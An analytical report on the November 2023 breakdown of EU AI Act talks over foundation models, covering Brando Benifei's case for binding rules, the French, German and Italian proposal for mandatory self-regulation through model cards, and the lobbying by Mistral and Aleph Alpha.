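# Brando Benifei and the French, German and Italian proposal for self-regulation of foundation models

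## How foundation models came to block the AI Act talks in November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the EU institutions agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Four weeks before the agreement, the talks broke down over whether the law should bind the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct instead. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) and one of its two lead negotiators on the Act, wanted binding rules and argued publicly against his own country's government.

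### A law about uses, and models without a fixed use

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, with stricter rules for uses that could cause more harm. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives examples at each level of risk. A few uses would be banned, including social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, assisting in robotic surgery, evaluating evidence for the police and verifying travel documents, would be allowed if the software met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Commission believed that the vast majority of AI, such as spam filters and video games, fell into neither group. These systems would carry no new duties, though the Commission suggested voluntary codes of conduct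 for them.

This only works if somebody knows what a system is for. A company that sells exam-scoring software knows, but the developer of a foundation model mostly does not, because it trains one model on a very broad body of data and other companies then adapt that model to tasks the developer may never have considered. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis points out that the same kind of model can be used for cancer detection, school writing tools and credit assessment, and that a bias or security gap in the model can spread into all of them. Under the 2021 text, the exam-scoring company would have borne the duties and had to answer for a model it had not built and could not fully inspect.

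The Commission left such models out of its April 2021 proposal because few people outside the field had heard of them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Within months, the Council, where member state governments vote on laws, began revising the text. Governments chair the Council in turn for six months each, and three successive presidencies rewrote the passage. Slovenia's draft exempted general-purpose AI until somebody put it to a specific use that the Act covered. Under France, the Council introduced the first real duties for general-purpose AI, which applied to any system that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such systems should meet the high-risk requirements in full.

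On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments adopted a negotiating mandate that was softer than the Czech proposal. According to the Council of the EU's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems, but only through a later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. Postponing the hard part made agreement easy. *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), by the research services of the Italian Senate and Chamber of Deputies, notes that the vote was unanimous, so France, Germany and Italy all supported the mandate.

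### Parliament's position of June 2023

Parliament took another six months, and by then everybody had heard of ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 MEPs adopted their own mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. It contained a new Article 28b, which addressed the developers of foundation models directly. The full text is in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Before putting a model on the market, a developer would have to:

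- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with the help of independent experts;
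- limit energy use and waste, and build the model so that its consumption can be measured;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that the models' output was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

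Article 28b applied to foundation models of any size, including open-source ones. But it was less severe than the list suggests. MEPs said they were not classing foundation models as high-risk. They also accepted that expertise for outside certification was lacking and that third-party auditing methods were still being developed, so they relied largely on developers' own assessments, with independent evaluators involved where appropriate. Developers would do most of the testing under Parliament's rules, much as they would under a code of conduct, but they would be legally obliged to do it.

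### Who was in the room

With both mandates in place, Parliament and the Council could start trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they and the Commission work out a common text. MEPs and government representatives meet in political sessions, and their staff prepare the wording in technical meetings in between. The agreed text becomes law only after Parliament and the Council have each voted for it.

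A rapporteur is the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a law and heads its negotiating team. The rapporteur drafts amendments, seeks a majority for them and speaks for Parliament in the trilogue, alongside "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. He or she can offer or reject a compromise, or walk out, but cannot commit Parliament to a deal and has no say in how governments vote in the Council. A rapporteur who strays too far from the mandate also risks losing the final vote.

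Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache were co-rapporteurs for the AI Act. Benifei belonged to the Socialists and Democrats, Parliament's main centre-left group, and led its delegation from Italy's Democratic Party. That party was in opposition to Giorgia Meloni's government.

Spain, which held the Council presidency for the second half of 2023, negotiated with Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. On 24 October the two sides came close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. This was a large concession by MEPs, since Article 28b had made no such distinction. Taylor Wessing notes that the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them from outside Europe.

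The Spanish presidency put the idea into a draft on 5 November. Every developer would have to document what its model could and could not do, and prove that it respected copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in the EU database, assess their systemic risks (the potential for harm on a large scale) and submit to audits. Bareis also mentions red-teaming before release, meaning deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The draft also covered general-purpose AI systems, the products built on such models. A provider that licensed its system to companies for risky uses would have to name those uses and give its customers the information they needed to comply.

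The remaining disagreement was over who would decide which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. MEPs wanted the criteria in the Act itself, where Parliament would vote on them. Such disagreements were ordinary at that stage of a negotiation, and there was no sign in this one that the talks would collapse.

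### The walkout of 10 November

Accounts differ on the day the talks collapsed and the kind of meeting where it happened. Taylor Wessing dates the collapse to 9 November, at a session of the Council's Telecommunications Working Party where several governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and says Parliament's representatives then ended the meeting two hours early. This cannot be quite right, because the working party consists of government officials and Parliament has no seat on it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on Monday 13 November, describes a technical trilogue the previous Friday, 10 November. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) and *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the same date.

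The dispute probably unfolded over two meetings on consecutive days. On Thursday 9 November, the large states turned against the tiered approach in discussions among themselves. On Friday 10 November, at a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI, Parliament's side found that the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, and left the room together. They had little reason to stay, since any concession Spain offered might lack the support of a majority of governments.

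It is less certain when Italy joined in. An IAPP report from the following week names two member states, France and Germany, which argued that the Act would hurt young European companies such as France's Mistral. Italy appears in accounts from late November, after the three governments had circulated a joint paper in favour of self-regulation. Taylor Wessing, writing on 27 November, place all three in opposition from the start, but their account also treats the two meetings as one.

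Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. He told the IAPP that, if asked that Friday, he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to 50-50. These are one insider's impressions, and such a large change in five days suggests he did not hold them firmly, but Zenner knew the file well.

### Could three governments stop the law?

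The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page lists two conditions that must both hold for the Council to pass a law. At least 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. The rule that matters most here is that a blocking minority needs at least four states. If only three vote against, the law passes even when the other 24 represent less than 65% of the population.

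For votes in 2023, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) put Germany at 18.59% of the EU's population, France at 15.16% and Italy at 13.32%. Together they had 47.07%, well above the roughly 35% that a blocking minority must represent. The other 24 states had 52.93%, about 54 million people too few to pass the Act. But a blocking minority also needs at least four states, so the three governments needed one more. Any other state would have been enough, even Malta, which had 520,971 inhabitants and 0.12% of the population.

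| Against or abstaining | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 52.93% | Passes, since only three oppose |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 52.81% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Luxembourg, Malta | 23 | 65.99% | Passes, since the 65% is met |

The last row shows why Italy's support mattered. Germany and France alone had 33.75% of the population. With Italy, they needed only one more government, of any size, whereas without it they would have needed at least two, and the two smallest states in the Union would not have been enough. Waiting until 2024 would not have changed this, since the three countries' combined share is 47.08% in that year's figures, which are in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023).

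Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) of 21 November went further and reported that with the three opposed, no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models was in sight. Strictly speaking, that was wrong, because the three could not block a majority unless a fourth government joined them or abstained. It was still a reasonable political forecast, since they needed only one more reluctant government out of 24. But governments would vote on the Act as a whole, so to stop the rules on foundation models this way, France, Germany and Italy would have had to block the bans and the high-risk rules too, a year after voting for a mandate that contained both.

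Even a modest threat to the talks was serious because little time remained. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December, Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January, and the European elections of June 2024 would produce a new Parliament. The IAPP expected that a failure in December could delay the law by at least another year. Foundation models were one of three open disputes. The others were over police use of facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, and how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the EU. Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" of the three and said that negotiators had to solve them all in parallel, so a blockage on one held up the rest.

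Spain tried to mediate with the governments concerned. The Telecommunications Working Party was to discuss the matter again on 23 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. Four days later, with nine days left, negotiators for Parliament and the Council held another technical meeting but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

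## What France, Germany and Italy proposed, and how Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for it

On 30 October 2023, eleven days before the walkout in Brussels, Italy's economy minister, Adolfo Urso, met his German and French counterparts, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome, along with industry representatives from each country. The three ministers had met in Berlin in June to discuss critical raw materials. The Rome communiqué, which appears in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industrial policy, such as venture capital, access to computing capacity and simpler procedures for cross-border projects. On the AI Act, the ministers asked for an innovation-friendly, risk-based approach with fewer administrative burdens, but they did not propose codes of conduct in the communiqué. Habeck came closest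 to the later position when he said that rules should apply where specific uses of AI create risks, and that general-purpose AI also needed innovation-friendly regulation.

Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI*, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that Habeck warned that if decisions were slow, Europe would "end up regulating a market that no longer exists". Le Maire wanted innovation and financing to come before regulation, and said ten times as much money was going into AI in the United States as in Europe.

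On the same day, as Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* notes, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and President Biden signed an executive order. The G7 code was voluntary, while the order required developers of very large foundation models to run safety tests and give the government the results. Urso seemed to prefer the American approach. According to Business24, he cited Biden's example at the Bletchley Park AI summit in England a few days later and called for binding rules on "complex systems", with risks analysed in advance. He may have meant finished products and not models, but Biden's order applied to models. Less than three weeks after the Rome meeting, his government signed a paper that followed the G7 code instead.

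### What the joint paper made mandatory

France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial position document, on Saturday 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. In the paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the governments accepted regulation of general-purpose AI systems but wanted to leave the models underlying them to codes of conduct. Under their proposal, the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powers it, as Meyer (2023) notes in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*.

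The governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the G7's principles and Article 69 of the Commission's draft Act, which covered voluntary codes for AI not classed as high-risk.

The compulsory element was a model card, which each developer would have to write and make available for every foundation model. The card would explain how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were, and it had to address "some level of transparency and security". The governments gave examples from current industry practice: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training, whose number is a rough measure of its size), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

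The governments called for mandatory model cards but set no minimum standard for the models themselves. They left the contents of the cards to "best practices within the developers community", so the companies writing them would largely decide what to include. Parliament's Article 28b would have obliged developers to look for risks and reduce them. Under the joint paper, a developer that found a serious bias could have met its duty by reporting it, and it is unclear whether one that never looked would have broken any rule. The governments also did not name the legal instrument that would make the cards compulsory.

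The proposal did not require anyone to check the model cards. Italy, France and Germany wrote that an "AI governance body" could help to develop guidelines and "could check" how developers applied them. Companies would be able to report a developer's breach of the code to this body, which should then make any suspected violation public. This was the strongest part of the proposal, because a developer may lose customers over a published suspicion. Jascha Bareis overlooks it in Verfassungsblog when he describes the plan as having no external check at all. He also asks how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and the joint paper contains no good answer to that.

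There would be no sanctions at first. Before any could exist, several things had to happen:

1. An observation period had to pass, whose length the governments left open.
2. Somebody had to observe and report repeated breaches of the codes' transparency requirements.
3. The developers had to leave those breaches uncorrected.
4. An analysis and impact assessment had to identify what had gone wrong and how best to address it.

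A sanction system "could" follow after these steps. A developer could have avoided sanctions by correcting its model card whenever somebody complained. Read literally, the text also tied sanctions only to breaches of transparency, so breaking a promise about security would not have made them more likely.

France, Germany and Italy rejected the tiered approach, which they called "two-tier", in one sentence and gave no reason. Under their proposal, OpenAI would have had to provide the same kind of model card for GPT-4 as a start-up would for its first small model.

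### Does the risk lie in the application?

The proposal depends on the claim that the dangers of AI come from how people use it and that the technology carries no inherent risk. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral, later made the same point to a parliamentary inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026) records him saying that the law does not regulate hammers but does forbid hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where the blow lands.

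The comparison also has a more practical problem. A carpenter can see that a hammer's head is loose and fix it. If a company builds exam-scoring software on somebody else's model and discovers that the model marks down essays by non-native speakers, it can filter the results, adapt the model as far as the developer allows, or switch to another one. But it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so the flaw remains for every other customer. Bareis concludes that the joint paper would have moved the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models.

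TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, signed by more than 50 experts and institutions. The signatories argued that a developer may violate people's privacy when it collects training data, before any application exists, and that rules on later uses cannot prevent this.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the joint paper and gave the best reply for the governments. It argued that a developer cannot foresee the many uses of its model and so cannot assess or reduce the risks effectively. A hospital and a bank face different risks from the same model and know more about them than its developer does. The governments also wanted the codes to ensure that information passed along the value chain. A developer that sold its own product, as OpenAI did, would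 have had duties for that product.

This argument is persuasive for risks that depend on how a model is used, but not for flaws in the model itself, many of which a developer can test for without knowing its customers. The governments accepted this when they listed bias studies and red-teaming among the contents of a model card, since both test the model. The card might have warned the exam-scoring company about the flaw, but nobody would have had to fix it.

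### Were the rules untested?

The governments had a stronger case for opposing "un-tested norms", because Parliament itself had accepted that methods for outside audits were still immature. Bitkom added that models were changing so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, told Reuters that the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area that was still technically and legally undefined. The governments wanted to let developers try out codes, to support those codes with technical standards that could change with the technology, and to consider sanctions once there was evidence of failures.

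In a post quoted by Meyer, the German MEP Axel Voss objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and duties to provide information, which was exactly what Parliament was asking for. It is hard to see why these norms would be mature enough for a code but not for a law. The G7 code was nineteen days old, so it was hardly a tested alternative.

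Existing practice was also a poor starting point. *Byte by byte*, a report by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, cites a Stanford University study of whether developers met Parliament's proposed requirements. Most fell short, and they rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and deployment. A defender of the joint paper could reasonably answer that a trial period would have shown which disclosures were useful before the EU fixed them in a law that takes years to amend. But somebody would have had to collect that evidence, and the proposed governance body had no duty to do so.

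### The burden on European companies

The political case was about competition. President Emmanuel Macron said, "We don’t want regulation that would stifle innovation." After a Franco-German cabinet meeting in October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. According to TIME, Habeck feared rules that only very large companies could manage, and named Aleph Alpha, the leading German developer of language models, as a company at risk.

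Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave some details to support this argument in May 2026, under oath before the same French inquiry. He said that Mistral needs a compliance team of five to deal with European rules on data protection, copyright and AI (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). A company with 1,000 employees can afford that, he said, but the prospect would frighten a new founder. He also argued that American companies have more lobbyists in Brussels and can use them to get new rules applied in their favour. Mistral had about 22 employees when it lobbied on the Act in 2023, so a compliance team of five would have been nearly a quarter of its staff.

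But if small companies cannot carry the burden, the obvious solution is a tiered approach. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the research organisation The Future Society estimated that the top tier then under discussion would include about ten developers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The three governments rejected this design, which would have put the strictest duties on their companies' American rivals. They also gave little weight to European companies that buy models, which would have had more to check for themselves if developers had lighter duties. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought Europe was far more likely to build applications on American models than to produce a rival to them.

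O's testimony suggests why a small developer might still dislike tiers. He objected that the law measures the power of the technology, not the size of the company, and that training powerful models will probably become easier. A start-up would enter the strict tier as soon as it caught up with the leaders, which is a real drawback. But in 2023 catching up took a lot of money, and O conceded that the rules were no problem for a company that had raised as much as Mistral.

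### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral was less than seven months old when the joint paper appeared. Mensch and two other researchers who had worked for large American companies founded it on 28 April 2023, and it raised €105 million within weeks. O was also a co-founder. He had advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and was then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the chair of the French inquiry, O held Mistral shares through his consultancy and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

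Much of what the public knows about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence. Their records of meetings are useful, but they don't show what the meetings achieved.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory writes in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded, and that its representatives dined with Macron at the Élysée Palace. O and Mensch sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI, alongside Google and Meta. In June 2023 O helped to organise an open letter in which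 more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's rules for foundation models. In October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

Vranken goes further and says that Cédric O played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose the rules. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Corporate Europe Observatory's most striking evidence is a post by Stanislas Polu, whose start-up Dust was also at the Élysée dinner. Polu marvelled that Macron had made an announcement based on something Polu had said a week earlier. The post did not mention the AI Act, and Macron was also announcing money for AI at the time, including €500 million for "champions" in June. Having just committed that money, the government had its own reasons to dislike strict rules for the industry.

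Corporate Europe Observatory says that the French ethics authority for public officials had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. The group does not identify a meeting at which he broke the lobbying restriction, and whether he was allowed to own his Mistral shares depends on the exact terms of the restriction on shares. It also quotes him saying in 2022, when he was a minister, that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if that meant having a different framework from America's.

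In 2026, Chatelain asked O about his apparent change of mind. O answered that his positions had not moved "d'un iota" and that the provisions he objected to had only entered the text in September 2023. His dates do not quite fit, since the open letter had attacked rules for foundation models in June 2023. His views may still have been consistent, since he could in 2022 support a law that regulated uses, as the Commission's proposal did, and a year later oppose one that regulated models.

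Mistral's argument was close to the governments'. Mensch told TIME that regulation should target "applications, not infrastructure". He said no other kind would be enforceable or keep American companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves. Two American companies had argued for regulating applications before his company existed. Minutes of a March 2023 meeting, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, show that Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on the risk of applications and not on the technology. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT.

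### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, the government's guest house outside Berlin. LobbyControl obtained lobby papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI models and not the models themselves. Andrulis took the same position in public on a panel with Habeck in October, accepting rules for "use cases" but not for the underlying technology.

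Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, says the German government "willingly opened its doors" and gave Aleph Alpha privileged access. The meetings support his claim about access. The claim that Berlin took its position from the company is an inference from the similarity between the lobby papers and the government's position. Microsoft and Bitkom took much the same position, so the similarity alone does not show whom the ministers were following.

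The German government was also interested in Aleph Alpha. In April 2023 an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because AI was getting so much media coverage. Wissing hoped the federal government would adopt an administrative system from the state of Baden-Württemberg that used Aleph Alpha's technology. When the company announced that it had raised $500 million, Habeck joined the press conference and said that Europe would gain little from having the best rules if it had no AI companies of its own. Aleph Alpha declared lobbying costs of only €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Since its lobbying operation was so small, the company probably owed its access more to ministers who wanted a national champion than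 to persistent lobbying.

An Aleph Alpha spokesperson told TIME that the company had advised German and EU bodies at public hearings on how large language models work, and had recommended which technological capabilities lawmakers should consider. The company later gave up developing frontier models, the business it had wanted to protect. By July 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, it had moved to services for businesses, including adapting models made by others. This made it partly a downstream company, of the kind that the joint paper would have left to deal with flaws in other developers' models.

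### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, two months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million in the start-up, which would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The deal looked bad because Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

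The timing gave them some grounds for suspicion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act for looser rules*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied. The overlap does not prove that the two companies coordinated, and their positions differed on an important point. In a paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told governments that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Mistral's campaign went further and sought no rules for models at all, but Microsoft could still gain from it. Google was closer to Mistral and asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

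On 15 March 2024, Baccini (2024), in *Benifei*, asked Benifei about Mistral's deal with Microsoft. Benifei, who had dealt with the pressure as a negotiator, said it was necessary to understand why Mistral had asked for looser rules to help new European developers while it had an agreement with Microsoft in place. He said "perhaps there were other interests" behind the pressure, but called it legitimate and said it had no effect on the final text. Smith's account does not establish that an agreement was in place, since talks that last some months may have been far from a deal in November.

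At the French hearing in May 2026, Mensch discussed Mistral's ties to American money but did not address Benifei's remark. When Chatelain asked whether Americans could buy the company, Mensch said that Mistral turned down such approaches and intended to stay independent, and that venture capital firms held less than 30% of its shares. He said Mistral would have been delighted to have European venture capital firms as investors, but there were none.

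## Benifei's case for binding rules, and his dispute with the Italian government

On 15 November 2023, five days after the walkout and three days before the joint paper, Benifei told the IAPP's European congress that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy. But he also said, "We want an agreement, we feel the urgency," according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

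The same day, Benifei said negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the Act and leaving them to a future EU body for AI and to implementing acts. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he said, as Agence Europe reports. He was objecting mildly, and to delegation rather than self-regulation. Rules made later by the Commission could still have bound developers, but Parliament would have had no vote on them. MEPs had resisted the same idea in October, over the criteria for the most powerful models. On 24 November, Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* noted that Benifei was still insisting on parliamentary oversight and did not want to hand key decisions to the planned AI Office, a new department of the Commission.

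After France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, the dispute was about whether to have binding rules for models at all, and Benifei became firmer. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he told the Italian news agency ANSA (Briganti, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*, 23 November 2023). He said a deal on 6 December would depend on the Council's "efforts" to reach a sufficiently ambitious compromise.

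That made the governments responsible for the outcome, but Benifei did not threaten to walk away or predict that the Act would fail. Other people said harsher things that week and the next. Amnesty International warned in the headline of its statement *EU* that the three governments risked "unravelling" the negotiations. In the statement, Secretary General Agnès Callamard told them not to undermine the Act by "bowing to the tech industry's claims". Taylor Wessing (2023) thought the governments' U-turn could endanger the entire law. An unnamed member of Parliament's negotiating team called the joint paper "a declaration of war", according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*, which cites Politico. Nothing identifies that person as Benifei, who used no such language under his own name. He was probably restrained partly because he would have to negotiate with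 the same governments again within days.

On 6 December, minutes before the trilogue began, Benifei spoke by video link to an event held by the news site Eunews. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) quotes him as feeling "moderate optimism", though he said the meeting might not be decisive. He said negotiators had settled the core of the law but still disagreed over "safety verification requirements for the most powerful models" and safeguards on surveillance. After 22 hours, they had agreed in principle on foundation models but were still arguing over police surveillance.

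### Why he thought codes of conduct would fail

Benifei never set out his case at length in those weeks, but his remarks to ANSA and Reuters amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers have no incentive to respect rules they impose on themselves.
2. The leadership crisis at OpenAI that month showed that the companies concerned are unstable.
3. The most powerful models carry systemic risk.
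4. The law must therefore impose clear duties, and authorities must be able to punish breaches.

Taken literally, the first premise is wrong. The joint paper provided for the publication of suspected breaches and allowed for sanctions later, which are incentives, though weak and distant ones.

Some evidence supports a more modest version. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, proposed a compromise for the Act and informally estimated what each disclosure would cost a developer, leaving out the cost of legal staff. Most items, such as a model's size, capabilities, permitted uses and the computing power spent on it, would cost very little because developers already collect this information for their own decisions or for clients. But the centre also found that developers were disclosing little and becoming less transparent. If publishing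 is cheap, customers want the information and companies still withhold it, then market pressure is not enough. Customers often cannot insist on disclosure because a large developer can dictate the terms of a contract. Developers also have a reason to withhold information about training data, since disclosing it may expose them to lawsuits.

### What the OpenAI crisis proved

On 17 November, the day before the joint paper, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. Benifei told Reuters that the drama showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). By the time ANSA published its interview with Benifei, Altman was back at OpenAI and most of the board that had dismissed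 him was leaving. In the interview, Benifei said the affair had exposed the instability "in the governance of companies that develop powerful models".

The crisis does show that a promise can depend too much on the person who made it. However, the joint paper would have placed its duties on companies, and a company's code does not lapse when the chief executive leaves. New managers might take it less seriously, and under the joint paper they would have faced few consequences for this at first.

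A bigger problem with the example is that none of the duties in Parliament's Article 28b concerned who runs a developer or how its board makes decisions. The closest was the duty to have a quality management system, which would not have kept Altman or the board members in their jobs. Teodora Groza, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), argues that product rules such as the AI Act cannot govern the choices that matter most for safety, including what to research and when to slow down. But she has no more faith in voluntary safeguards. OpenAI had placed its business under the control of a charity so that its public mission would come before profit, and this arrangement gave way within days under pressure from Microsoft. Groza wants legal duties on governance itself, such as requiring companies to have safety boards with independent experts or to admit observers appointed by a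 regulator.

Her account supports Benifei's distrust of voluntary promises but not his remedy. It may also understate what product rules can do, since a company that faces a fine for releasing an untested model has a reason to slow down no matter who is in charge. On the best reading, Benifei's point is that the law could not have prevented the crisis, but the duty to test and document the models would still have applied afterward.

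Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, drew a more useful lesson from the affair, telling Reuters that it showed a lack of transparency and a dependence on "a few influential companies". If OpenAI suddenly collapsed, for whatever reason, businesses that build on its models would have a problem, but documentation rules would at least let them know what they had been relying on. Her statement also showed that not all EU governments agreed with France, Germany and Italy.

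### Does power make a model a systemic risk?

Benifei told ANSA that powerful models were "those that entail a systemic risk", as if the two were the same. A highly capable model could be dangerous even if only a few people used it, for example to carry out a large cyberattack. A less capable model could also do widespread harm if thousands of companies built products on it and all inherited the same flaw. Stanford CRFM therefore wanted the strict tier to depend on a model's demonstrated impact, which authorities might measure by counting its paying customers, the applications built on it or the users of those applications. Under that test, a new and very powerful model would escape the strict duties until it was widely used, even if a few people could already use it for a cyberattack.

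The argument still depends heavily on the third premise. The incentive problem applies to small developers as much as to large ones, so it cannot explain why Benifei would accept a code for some and demand a law for others. The explanation has to be how much harm a broken promise could do.

His conclusion is stronger for some duties than for others. An authority can easily check whether a developer has published its test results or given its customers the technical documentation. It is much harder to decide whether a model is "appropriately" safe, especially while methods for outside audits are immature, and a fine for breaking such a duty would invite years of litigation. After the December agreement, in the S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, Benifei said of Parliament's position on powerful models that "we really wanted enforceability",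 but a duty that nobody knows how to measure provides little of it.

### How far he moved from Parliament's June text

ANSA reported that Benifei was open to limiting the rules to "models for general use". Foundation models are general-purpose almost by definition, so taken literally this would have conceded almost nothing. He probably meant that only the most powerful models would face strict rules, since the rest of the interview was about those. That was a large step away from Article 28b, but Parliament's negotiators had already come close to taking it on 24 October.

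Agence Europe reported on 27 November that Parliament's negotiators had made a further concession and were now willing to accept a code of conduct, provided that the Act added some basic duties. They also suggested that the criteria for sorting models could change with the technology and that models used in fundamental research could be exempt.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Parliament's negotiators, 27 November | Joint paper, 18 November |
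|---|---|---|---|
| Most foundation models | Binding duties to reduce risks, test and document | Code of conduct, plus basic duties such as supplying technical information | Code of conduct with a compulsory model card |
| Most powerful models | The same duties | Binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact | The same model card |
| Who checks | Mainly the developers, with independent experts | Possibly the AI Office | A governance body that "could" check |

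For most developers, Parliament was close to giving up the duty to reduce risks and keeping only a duty to describe the model. Stanford CRFM's compromise gives an idea of what this would have meant. The centre kept Parliament's transparency duties for all commercial developers but applied the duties on data quality, energy efficiency and illegal content only to high-impact models. The June text also required developers to explain any risks that "cannot be mitigated", which the centre proposed changing to "are not mitigated". A developer could then leave in place a flaw it knew how to fix, as long as it gave a reason.

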